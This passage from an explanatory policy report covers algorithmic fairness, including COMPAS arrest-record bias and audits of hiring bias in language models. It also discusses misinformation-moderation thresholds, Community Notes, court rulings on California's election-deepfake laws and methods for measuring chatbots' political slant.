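These results apply most directly to a rule that requires equal rates, which American discrimination law generally does not. Employers can keep a test that predicts good work by defending it as a business necessity, and dropping a test that predicts nothing doesn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy suffers mainly when employers have a useful test but can't prove it is useful, or drop it because they fear a lawsuit.

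### When the records are wrong

Every figure about COMPAS uses new arrests as the measure of new crimes, but Chouldechova warns that the two are different. According to the FBI statistics she cites, police forces cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, both the program and the test of it will be biased.

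Suppose instead that 300 defendants in each town commit another crime, but Easton has more patrols, so the police catch 200 there and 100 in Weston. A program that predicts arrests perfectly flags 200 people in Easton and 100 in Weston. A rule requiring equal selection rates makes it flag 150 in each town. Judged by the arrest records, it now misses 50 offenders in Easton and wrongly flags 50 people in Weston, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 95%.

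But Weston has 200 offenders whom nobody caught. If the 50 extra people come from that group, the program identifies 300 real offenders, as many as before, and the loss exists only in the records. If the program picks the extra 50 at random from everyone in Weston without a new arrest, only about 11 of them will be offenders, and most of the loss is real. Someone who has only the arrest records can't tell these two cases apart.

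Defenders of fairness rules can't dismiss every measured loss of accuracy on these grounds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crime, which the police solve more often than theft, so the problem affects their estimates less than it would affect estimates based on all arrests. The same doubt applies to many other records that companies use. A hiring program trained on supervisors' ratings will reproduce the supervisors' prejudices, and it will appear highly accurate when tested against more of those ratings.

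### Two assumptions about people and records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that people who disagree about fair algorithms often start from different assumptions about what the records leave out. In their main example, a college wants to admit students with potential, which includes grit, or perseverance towards a goal. The college can't observe grit and has only a score from a survey in which applicants describe themselves. Friedler and colleagues call the true qualities the construct space and the recorded features the observed space.

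One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the records are accurate apart from small errors, so applicants with similar grit get similar scores. If that is true, the college can be fair by treating applicants with similar scores alike, even if it admits more people from one group than another.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that grit and other relevant qualities are distributed similarly in every group. On this assumption, if one group has lower scores, the survey must be flawed, and the college can avoid discrimination by admitting similar shares of each group.

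Each method works if its own assumption is true. If a college equalises admissions when the groups actually differ in ability, it discriminates against the more able group by treating its members worse than less able applicants from the other group. If the college relies on a distorted survey, its admissions decisions repeat the distortion.

Data can sometimes test these assumptions, but the records in question are not enough on their own. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, point out that the true outcome typically cannot be measured, so in practice nobody knows whether it is the same for both groups. An independent measurement can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a college entrance test, work differently for African Americans, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their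 ability. In the health-care study, diagnoses and blood tests showed that costs understated how ill Black patients were.

The same patients were not equally healthy either. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, and the original program, though biased, already gave them 17.7% of the automatic places. A rule requiring equal selection rates would therefore have reduced the number of Black patients who got help. Both assumptions were false, and finding out who needed care took a better measure of health.

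"We're all equal" also has a moral version, which no data can refute. Someone may accept that two groups differ today and still think that people shouldn't lose out because of things they couldn't control, such as a bad local school. The bank whose southern customers inherited less wealth has to decide whether it shares that view. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, a scholar who suggested that people disagree about when in life society should stop equalizing opportunities and start holding individuals responsible. An admissions officer who puts that point after high school will discount differences in grades between rich and poor districts, while one who puts it earlier will take the grades at face value.

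### Language models that read job applications

Researchers have recently tested language models for bias by giving them applications that differ only in signs of race or sex. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer an applicant a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

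GPT-3.5, the only model in the test from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found at 108 of the largest American companies. No later model favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear difference by race or sex.

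Most of these gaps are small, and even GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. But an employer with 100,000 applicants would still turn people away because of their names.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model's task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Part of the gap came from the wording, because the researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When they used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models but not others.

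A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tests models in a Japanese setting, reviews earlier experiments that mostly found a preference for women, including one with 22 models and 70 professions. The paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. An auditor who tested only interviews or only salaries would reach the wrong conclusion about many of these models.

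Both sides of the American dispute can use these results. Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training explain why the preference reversed after 2023, but they did not test this. If they are right, developers who tried to remove one bias created the opposite one, much as Google did with Gemini's pictures. Simple instructions don't reliably prevent this. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail, and the models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. But GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that developers can remove both biases.

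Removing either preference should not make a model worse at choosing staff, because the applicants in each pair had the same qualifications. The experiments measured unequal treatment, not accuracy, since none of them followed real employees to see who did the job well. Even if sex did help to predict something useful, such as how long people stay, an employer who marked down women for that reason would be engaging in disparate treatment.

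In lending, more accurate prediction can make results less equal, even if no one builds prejudice into the model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and co-authors, who found that machine learning could predict credit outcomes more accurately but also widen the differences between racial groups, because some groups gained more from the better predictions than others.

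### The National Consumer Law Center's argument

The National Consumer Law Center argues that a biased system is usually a badly built one, disputing the FTC's claim that bias corrections can deceive users. The system's developer may have used data that leave some people out, labelled the data in a prejudiced way, chosen the wrong thing to predict, or applied patterns from one situation to another where they don't hold. The center adds that lenders' tests for discrimination are part of checking that their models work, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, encourages such tests.

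This describes the health-care program well, because its developer chose the wrong thing to predict. It also describes facial recognition. The center is right about testing, because a company that measures its errors by group learns about its system without making it less accurate.

The center's claim about debiasing is too broad. Debiasing can mean replacing a bad measure of health, but it can also mean using different cut-offs for different races, which would have raised violent crime in Broward County if the risk estimates were right. The center gives no measurements of accuracy before and after a correction, and some of its examples aren't about accuracy. One is the property company Redfin, which critics accused of excluding communities of color by offering no marketing service for homes below a minimum price. Redfin could have known the price of every home perfectly and still have excluded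 the same people, so if the policy was wrong, it was because it was unfair.

### How to find out

Companies and regulators can settle the factual question of whether a fairness requirement reduces accuracy by testing one system at a time. The warehouse company, for example, could build one version of its program that marks applicants down for career gaps and another that ignores the gaps. It could then count each version's mistakes, separately for men and women, on applicants whose records weren't used to build either version.

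The company knows how long people stay only if it hired them, and the old program decided who got an interview. To learn how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, the company would have to hire some applicants at random and follow them for a year. Banks can run the same kind of test by approving a few small loans that their program would refuse. Courts can't easily release defendants who may be dangerous as a test, which is one reason the argument over COMPAS has been so hard to settle.

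The company should also test both versions against more than one outcome, since a program that predicts who will stay may be poor at predicting who packs boxes correctly. If the version without career gaps predicts both outcomes as well as the other version, dropping the gaps does not reduce accuracy. If it does worse, the company can tell the regulator how many more people would leave or how many more boxes would be packed incorrectly, and how many more women would get an interview.

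## Can a rule identify misinformation without taking sides?

The warehouse company can check its program's predictions by waiting a year to see who leaves, but people who enforce a misinformation rule often have to act before anyone knows whether a claim is true. They have to decide whether the claim is false, whether a true claim misleads people, and whether to do anything about it. The White House told NIST to remove the word "misinformation" from its AI risk framework, but an official who enforces the federal truth-seeking principle still has to decide which of a model's answers are true.

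### False claims and misleading ones

Some claims are easy to check. If a chatbot tells voters that the polls close at 9 p.m. when they close at 8, Republicans and Democrats can look up the same official time. Political claims are often harder. "The mayor cut the school budget" can be true after adjusting for inflation but false in plain dollars. "The new bridge will bring 5,000 jobs" is a forecast, and even after the bridge opens, people will argue about which jobs it brought.

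In 2013, the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler criticised how fact-checkers handle such cases. They complained that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it contained one, and rate predictions of future events. In their view, fact-checkers wrongly assume that political facts are unambiguous, so a politician who disagrees with a fact-checker looks like a liar. This is a strong objection to giving a complicated speech a single verdict, but it hardly applies to a correction about polling hours.

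A true claim can also mislead. Suppose a town has 9,000 vaccinated residents and 1,000 unvaccinated ones, and a disease kills nine of the vaccinated and five of the unvaccinated. A chatbot that says "most of the people who died were vaccinated" is right, since nine of the 14 were. But the disease killed 1 in 1,000 vaccinated people and 5 in 1,000 unvaccinated people. A reader who sees only the chatbot's sentence may conclude that the vaccine is useless.

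Researchers can partly test whether a sentence misleads people. They could show the sentence to half of a group of 500 people, ask all 500 which group was more likely to die, and compare the answers. If the people who saw the sentence make more mistakes, it misled them. But the result can depend on which question the researchers choose. Suppose the town's health agency had implied that the vaccine prevented every death. Researchers who ask whether a vaccinated person can die of the disease may find that the same sentence left readers better informed. Deciding which false impression matters more is a value judgment, and the agency's critics and staff may disagree about it.

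### How much evidence is enough

People may have to act on incomplete evidence even when a claim is plainly either true or false, a problem known as inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe, because a mistake could kill someone. Statistical conventions don't remove the choice of how much evidence to require. A researcher who uses the common 5% standard will report an effect in about one of every 20 studies where there is none, and Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such figures.

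The dioxin study shows how the choice can affect policy. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) explains that a stricter standard of proof produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but they were so expensive that toxicologists often had to choose which error to risk. Counting every borderline slide as healthy would make dioxin look safer and encourage lax regulation, while counting them all as cancerous would encourage rules that cost industry money for no benefit. In 1990 seven pathologists re-examined the slides at the paper industry's request and settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation as a result.

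Douglas considers whether pathologists could avoid bias by not knowing which rats had received dioxin. In the dioxin study they could often tell, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. A fact-checking organisation could similarly hide the speaker's name and party from its staff. That might work for a claim about unemployment, but a checker who reads that Democrats stole the 2020 election could probably guess the speaker's party.

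*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that scientists should report only probabilities, and gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. If scientists report the probability that it is safe, instead of declaring it safe or unsafe, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether that is high enough. Similarly, a fact-checker could report that a claim has a 70% chance of being false and let editors, platforms and readers decide what to do with it.

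Jeffrey admitted that this proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how to assign the probabilities, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without saying how likely they are to be true. He replied to Rudner that scientists needn't "accept" probabilities either, but still considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists can foresee the harm a mistaken statement will do. Outsiders also rarely hear about scientists' small decisions, such as how to classify a slide, and so can't make them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

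Jeffrey's proposal is still a good division of labour. If a fact-checker publishes a probability and the reasons for it, people with different priorities can use the same work. A chatbot can also tell users that a claim is probably false. But a filter either blocks a claim or lets it through, so someone has to turn the probability into a decision.

### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability that a claim is false. Let S be the cost of wrongly suppressing a true claim, and L the cost of wrongly letting a false one through. Suppressing the claim is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × S. The expected cost of letting it through is p × L. Suppression therefore has the lower expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × S, which is the same as:

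p > S / (S + L)

Suppose two claims each have a 70% chance of being false. One is a rumour that a candidate for mayor took a bribe. If a platform suppresses the rumour and it is true, voters may elect a corrupt mayor. If the platform leaves it up and it is false, the candidate can at least deny it. The other claim recommends a home remedy for fever in babies. Parents who miss a good remedy have others to try, while a bad one could poison a child.

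| | Bribery rumour | Fever remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly suppressing it (S) | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of wrongly letting it through (L) | 1 | 4 |
| Expected cost of suppressing it | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Expected cost of letting it through | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Suppress if the chance that it is false exceeds | 80% | 20% |
| Decision at 70% | Publish | Suppress |

The candidate's supporters might set S at 1 and L at 4 for the rumour, because a false accusation just before an election could make an honest candidate lose. They would then want the platform to suppress the rumour, while still agreeing that it has a 70% chance of being false. More fact-checking could change the 70% estimate, but it can't determine whose values for S and L are right.

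A rule can still prevent the most obvious kind of bias. Lawmakers or companies can decide how heavily to weigh mistakes about a whole class of claims, such as accusations of crime against candidates, before they know which party each claim will hurt. If an official then uses a threshold of 80% for rumours about one party and 20% for rumours about the other, outsiders can discover this by comparing how the official treated claims with similar evidence.

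Milder measures also change the calculation. Suppose a platform can label the bribery rumour as unconfirmed, and the label halves the harm if the rumour is false but does only 0.5 of harm if it is true. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 0.5 from doubting a true rumour plus 0.7 × 0.5 from spreading a false one. The total is 0.5, which is lower than for publishing the rumour without a label (0.7) or suppressing it (1.2).

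### Fact-checkers and politically balanced panels

The formula's reliability depends on the probability put into it, and conservatives often suspect that fact-checkers lean left. Researchers can test this by comparing fact-checkers' ratings with those of panels of ordinary people drawn equally from both parties. If fact-checkers were marking down conservative news outlets for political reasons, the panels should rate those outlets much more favourably.

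In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (2022), Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand used verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact to score Twitter users by the accuracy of the public figures they followed. Users who followed less accurate figures shared news from lower-quality outlets. This was true whether fact-checkers or politically balanced panels rated the outlets, and after the researchers adjusted for users' ideology.

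A larger study, *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of comparison to examine complaints that platforms punish conservatives unfairly. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy 60 news sites were, and so did politically balanced groups of laypeople. Twenty of the sites were mainstream, 20 were highly partisan and 20 published fake news. The researchers then looked at 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half of whom had used a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one.

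The users with Trump hashtags shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites under either set of ratings, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). The difference remained when only Republican laypeople rated the sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed similar associations between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

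These results make it hard to attribute the difference to liberal fact-checkers. But the results concern news sites, and people may agree that a site is unreliable while disagreeing about a particular story on it. An unreliable site can also publish a true story, which these studies would still count as low-quality news. Finally, a panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats prevents one party from outvoting the other, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that both parties make.

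### A neutral rule with unequal results

By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the users who had shared Trump hashtags and 4.5% of those who had shared Biden hashtags. Mosleh and colleagues argue that this gap is not evidence of bias, because the Trump group shared more misinformation, so even a neutral policy would have suspended more of its members.

Suppose two political camps have 1,000 users each, and 200 people in the red camp and 50 in the blue camp regularly post false stories. A platform catches 80% of the offenders in each camp and wrongly suspends 2% of everyone else. It suspends 176 red users (160 offenders and 16 innocent people) and 59 blue users (40 offenders and 19 innocent people). The platform treats the camps identically but suspends about three times as many red users.

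Blue users also have grounds to complain, because about a third of the suspended blue users were innocent, compared with 9% of the suspended red users. This is the same conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable verdicts that Chouldechova found in risk scores.

A biased platform could produce the same totals by suspending more innocent red users and overlooking more red offenders. To tell the difference, researchers need to know who broke the rules as well as whom the platform suspended. Mosleh and colleagues had a good measure of the news people shared, but they did not know why Twitter suspended each account. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out platform bias. Rand also warns that these politically active users don't represent Americans in general, and says that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

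### Community Notes and language models

X, formerly Twitter, has replaced professional fact-checking with Community Notes. Any participating user can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and others vote on whether the note is helpful. X publishes the note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Supporters hoped this requirement would avoid the bias they saw in fact-checkers.

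*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes that users wrote between January 2023 and June 2024. The researchers estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
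| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Helpful notes appeared on 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic posts. The researchers estimated party from a user's connections in two ways, and the ratio was 1.7 with one method alone and 2.1 with the other. The difference was largest for health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest for the economy, where they had written 64%.

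Two other explanations seem unlikely. Democrats wrote the majority of a random sample of 474,394 posts, so the gap probably doesn't exist because Republicans post more. Democrats might also propose more notes, since people tend to flag the other side, and that could explain the 60% in the first row of the table. But the need for agreement across political lines should then have reduced the gap among helpful notes, and the gap grew. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status.

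Only about 9% of proposed Community Notes were rated helpful. Many of the others were probably wrong or pointless, but the requirement for agreement must also have blocked some correct notes that one side would not accept. In terms of the formula, Community Notes sets a high S, which means it avoids wrongly labelling posts but misses many false ones. It is most likely to miss a false claim that nearly everyone in one party believes.

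Language models can check far more claims than people can, and X users often ask Grok whether a post is true. But a developer has to decide how sure a model must be before it calls a claim false. A model that learned from fact-checkers' articles may share their biases, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that either is right. A better test would use claims from both parties that were uncertain until later evidence settled them. Researchers could give the model only the early evidence, then count for each party how many true claims it called false and how many false claims it missed.

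### California's laws on election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. It used an AI imitation of Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labelled the video a parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it. In September, Newsom signed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made or altered with software. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

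One California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes him as saying, "No parts of the statute are severable." He did not rule on whether AB 2655 violated free speech, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026.

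The other law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed the content. It covered realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez explained why the law violated the First Amendment.

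The judge found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A supporter could post a fake video of a senator rescuing a child from a river, but an opponent could not post one of the senator pushing the child in. The law treated both political parties alike but favored candidates over their critics.

Mendez also found the law too vague, because its tests for harm "inherently rely on value judgments." He gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's base and drive away other voters, so whether it does harm depends on who sees it. A poll could measure the overall effect, but someone posting a joke can't commission one first. The state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

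Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited robocalls in New Hampshire that used a fake Biden voice to tell people not to vote. But when a law restricts political speech because of its content, the state must show that no less restrictive measure would work. AB 2839 went well beyond the old exceptions for defamation and fraud. It did not require actual harm, and anyone who received a fake could sue over it. It allowed satire only with a disclaimer, which in many cases would have filled the whole screen and, he said, "would kill the joke."

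Mendez suggested narrower laws. California could ban false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could also allow only harmed candidates to sue. Another option he suggested was relying on replies and fact-checks. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for that, but the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes and Grok, and Mendez held that California had not shown such methods would fail. Since X publishes only a small share of proposed notes, he may be too confident in that alternative.

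Other courts have since reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law that banned distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking another new law on election deepfakes (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

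These laws regulated people and platforms that spread fakes, not developers whose models create them. But a law that made developers block any video likely to hurt a candidate would make the same distinction between criticism and praise, and probably face the same objection. A law against chatbots giving the wrong polling hours would be much easier to defend. Section 230 may help AI developers less than it helped X, because it protects companies from liability for other people's content, and a chatbot writes its own answers.

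American courts have in effect set the threshold S very high for laws on political speech. They would rather let many false claims circulate than allow the government to suppress a true claim or a joke. That is also a value judgment. It limits only the government, so a company that runs a chatbot can choose a lower threshold for its own product.

### Who decides what the errors cost

Researchers can measure how often a checker is wrong, how well checkers agree and whether one party shares more falsehoods than the other. None of these measurements shows how many true claims it is worth suppressing to stop one false claim, though surveys can show what people think about that.

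Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) asked a politically balanced panel whether platforms should add a warning to each of 368 news articles, show it to fewer people, or remove it. The panel disagreed about many of the articles. Majorities supported warnings more often than removal, which makes sense if people think wrongly removing an article is worse than wrongly labelling it.

People also consider the harm from a false claim. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* asked 2,564 people whether they would remove posts that denied election results, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination. People were more willing to remove posts with severe consequences, as the formula suggests. But Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts on all four subjects. A threshold that seems reasonable to most Democrats may therefore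 look like censorship to many Republicans, even if both accept the same facts about each post.

Legislators could look for measures that both groups tolerate. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) reports a survey of 1,010 American social media users about ten measures against misinformation, to be carried out by either the government or the platforms. Support depended on how fair, effective and intrusive people thought each measure was. Such surveys can help legislators choose a threshold that most people will accept. They can't show that the majority has judged the harms correctly, especially when the people who would lose most from a wrongly suppressed claim are a minority.

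## Can a model's political neutrality be defined and measured?

A government that requires AI models to be neutral needs a way to measure neutrality. Researchers and AI companies have devised many tests of political slant, the tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side. Slant has to be defined relative to a particular test, because a model can look balanced on one test and heavily slanted on another. Anyone who designs a test first has to decide what a neutral model would do, and designers have given four main answers.

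| Test | What the testers do | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | Have the model agree or disagree with set statements | A score in the middle of the scale |
| Paired prompts | Send matching requests from opposite sides | Equal help and a similar tone for both sides |
| User ratings | Ask people from both parties which side an answer favours | Neither party sees a slant |
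| Classification of free answers | Let the model write freely, then label what it wrote | No consistent stance, or arguments from both sides |

All four examine what a model produces, so none can establish neutrality of aim. A developer could fail any of them by accident.

### Fixed questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the site places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers began giving the quiz to chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. A model counts as neutral on this test if it lands in the middle, though the middle is also a political position.

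The Political Compass quiz has no neutral option, so it can't record an answer that argues both sides. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. When the researchers removed that pressure, four OpenAI models gave one usable answer in 248 attempts. The researchers then read 100 unusable answers from ten models and found that 63% set out arguments for both sides, which many people would call neutral.

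The researchers also pressured the models, for example by warning that the user would lose their job unless the model chose. Some models then chose, and others stopped answering. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Such small changes in wording reversed its answer on 23 of the 62 statements. Its place on the map could move further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

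Finally, they asked for free writing, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the quiz and mostly disagreed in its free writing, and no statement moved the other way. They concluded that researchers should test models in the situations where people use them and limit their claims to those situations.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the quiz, partly because earlier work found that models lean in the same direction on many different questionnaires. The 2024 experiments are consistent with this, since both models tested with different wordings stayed in the left-libertarian quarter every time. A questionnaire can therefore show roughly which way a model leans, but it is a poor way to measure how far.

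Political quizzes are probably more useful for comparing chatbots over time than for placing one chatbot on the political spectrum. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on quizzes given to seven chatbots and concludes that all but Grok had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington.

### Paired prompts

In a paired test, neutrality means treating political sides equally. Testers send a model two requests that differ only in their political side and compare the answers. A model that argues strongly for both sides can still pass.

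Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used such a test to look for slant that users would struggle to notice in a single answer. One of their examples asked GPT-5.5 to criticise two religions. It works like this:

1. **Match the subjects.** The researchers pair subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics. They treat Christianity as the right's subject and Islam as the left's.
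2. **Send the same request.** GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity, covering sexual abuse, colonialism, hypocrisy and more. It declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a shorter criticism of particular laws, movements and interpretations.
3. **Compare the tone.** Another model reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques of slanting. In this pair, GPT-5.5 blamed Christianity itself for harms but blamed extremists or patriarchal readings for harms connected with Islam. The grader decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
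4. **Grade the help.** The grader marks each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The answer about Christianity gave the user what they asked for, while the other did so only in part.
5. **Average the results.** The researchers repeat this for many pairs and calculate one percentage for tone and another for help.

Both percentages are necessary because a model can score well on either one and still behave badly. A model that hedges everything has a consistent tone but is of little use, while one that enthusiastically adopts whatever view the user suggests is helpful but manipulates each user.

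The percentage for help can hide bias. A model that helps one side fully and refuses the other gets the same average as a model that half-helps both sides, though only the first is biased. The testers would have to report the gap within each pair to tell the two models apart.

The choice of pairs is also debatable. Muslims are a small minority in the United States, and some people might think a chatbot should take more care when criticising a minority's religion. Others would say believers deserve the same treatment however many people share their religion. The test relies on the second view when it counts the difference as bias.

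Leading models did badly on tone. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among them at 47.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, and Grok 4.3 scored lowest at 25.2%. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to treat opposing prompts alike. Its score for tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for help from 51.6% to 95.1%. Developers can evidently train models to score better on this measure, although the training rewarded much the same qualities as the test.

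Anthropic had published a gentler paired test six months earlier. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with requests ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. A grader checked whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
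| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic also counted how often models acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusals were rare. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

The company was testing its own products against its rivals', and it gave Claude its usual system prompt but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. The top four scores are also too close to rank.

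Scores of 95% on this test and 38% on the other can both be correct. Anthropic points out that the more features a tester compares, the fewer models will pass. Nearly every model would fail if both answers had to contain the word "although" in the same place, but a tester who compared only their length would miss loaded language. Testers have to decide how much difference is acceptable, much as regulators did when they chose the four-fifths threshold for hiring tests.

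### Ratings by users of both parties

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide whether models' answers were politically slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes how participants compared answers in pairs and judged their slant. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 evaluations.

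*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans thought the models of all eight companies leaned left, and Democrats thought those of seven companies did. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, whose owner promotes them as an alternative to "woke" AI, had the second-strongest perceived left-leaning slant. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

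One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and people saw the answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for each side and noted that the states disagree. Such instructions generally made answers seem less slanted, and people thought those answers were better.

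The most persuasive finding in this study is that Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant. If only Republicans had seen one, they might simply have disliked answers they disagreed with, but it is much harder to explain why Democrats would invent a bias in their own favour.

But readers can only judge what they notice. Someone who has never heard an argument for school vouchers won't realize that a chatbot has left it out. According to Harrison, Hall acknowledges that people may also see a false answer as neutral or a true one as slanted. Hall thinks some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh how slanted an answer seems. Surveys on this scale are also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

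### Classifying what a model writes

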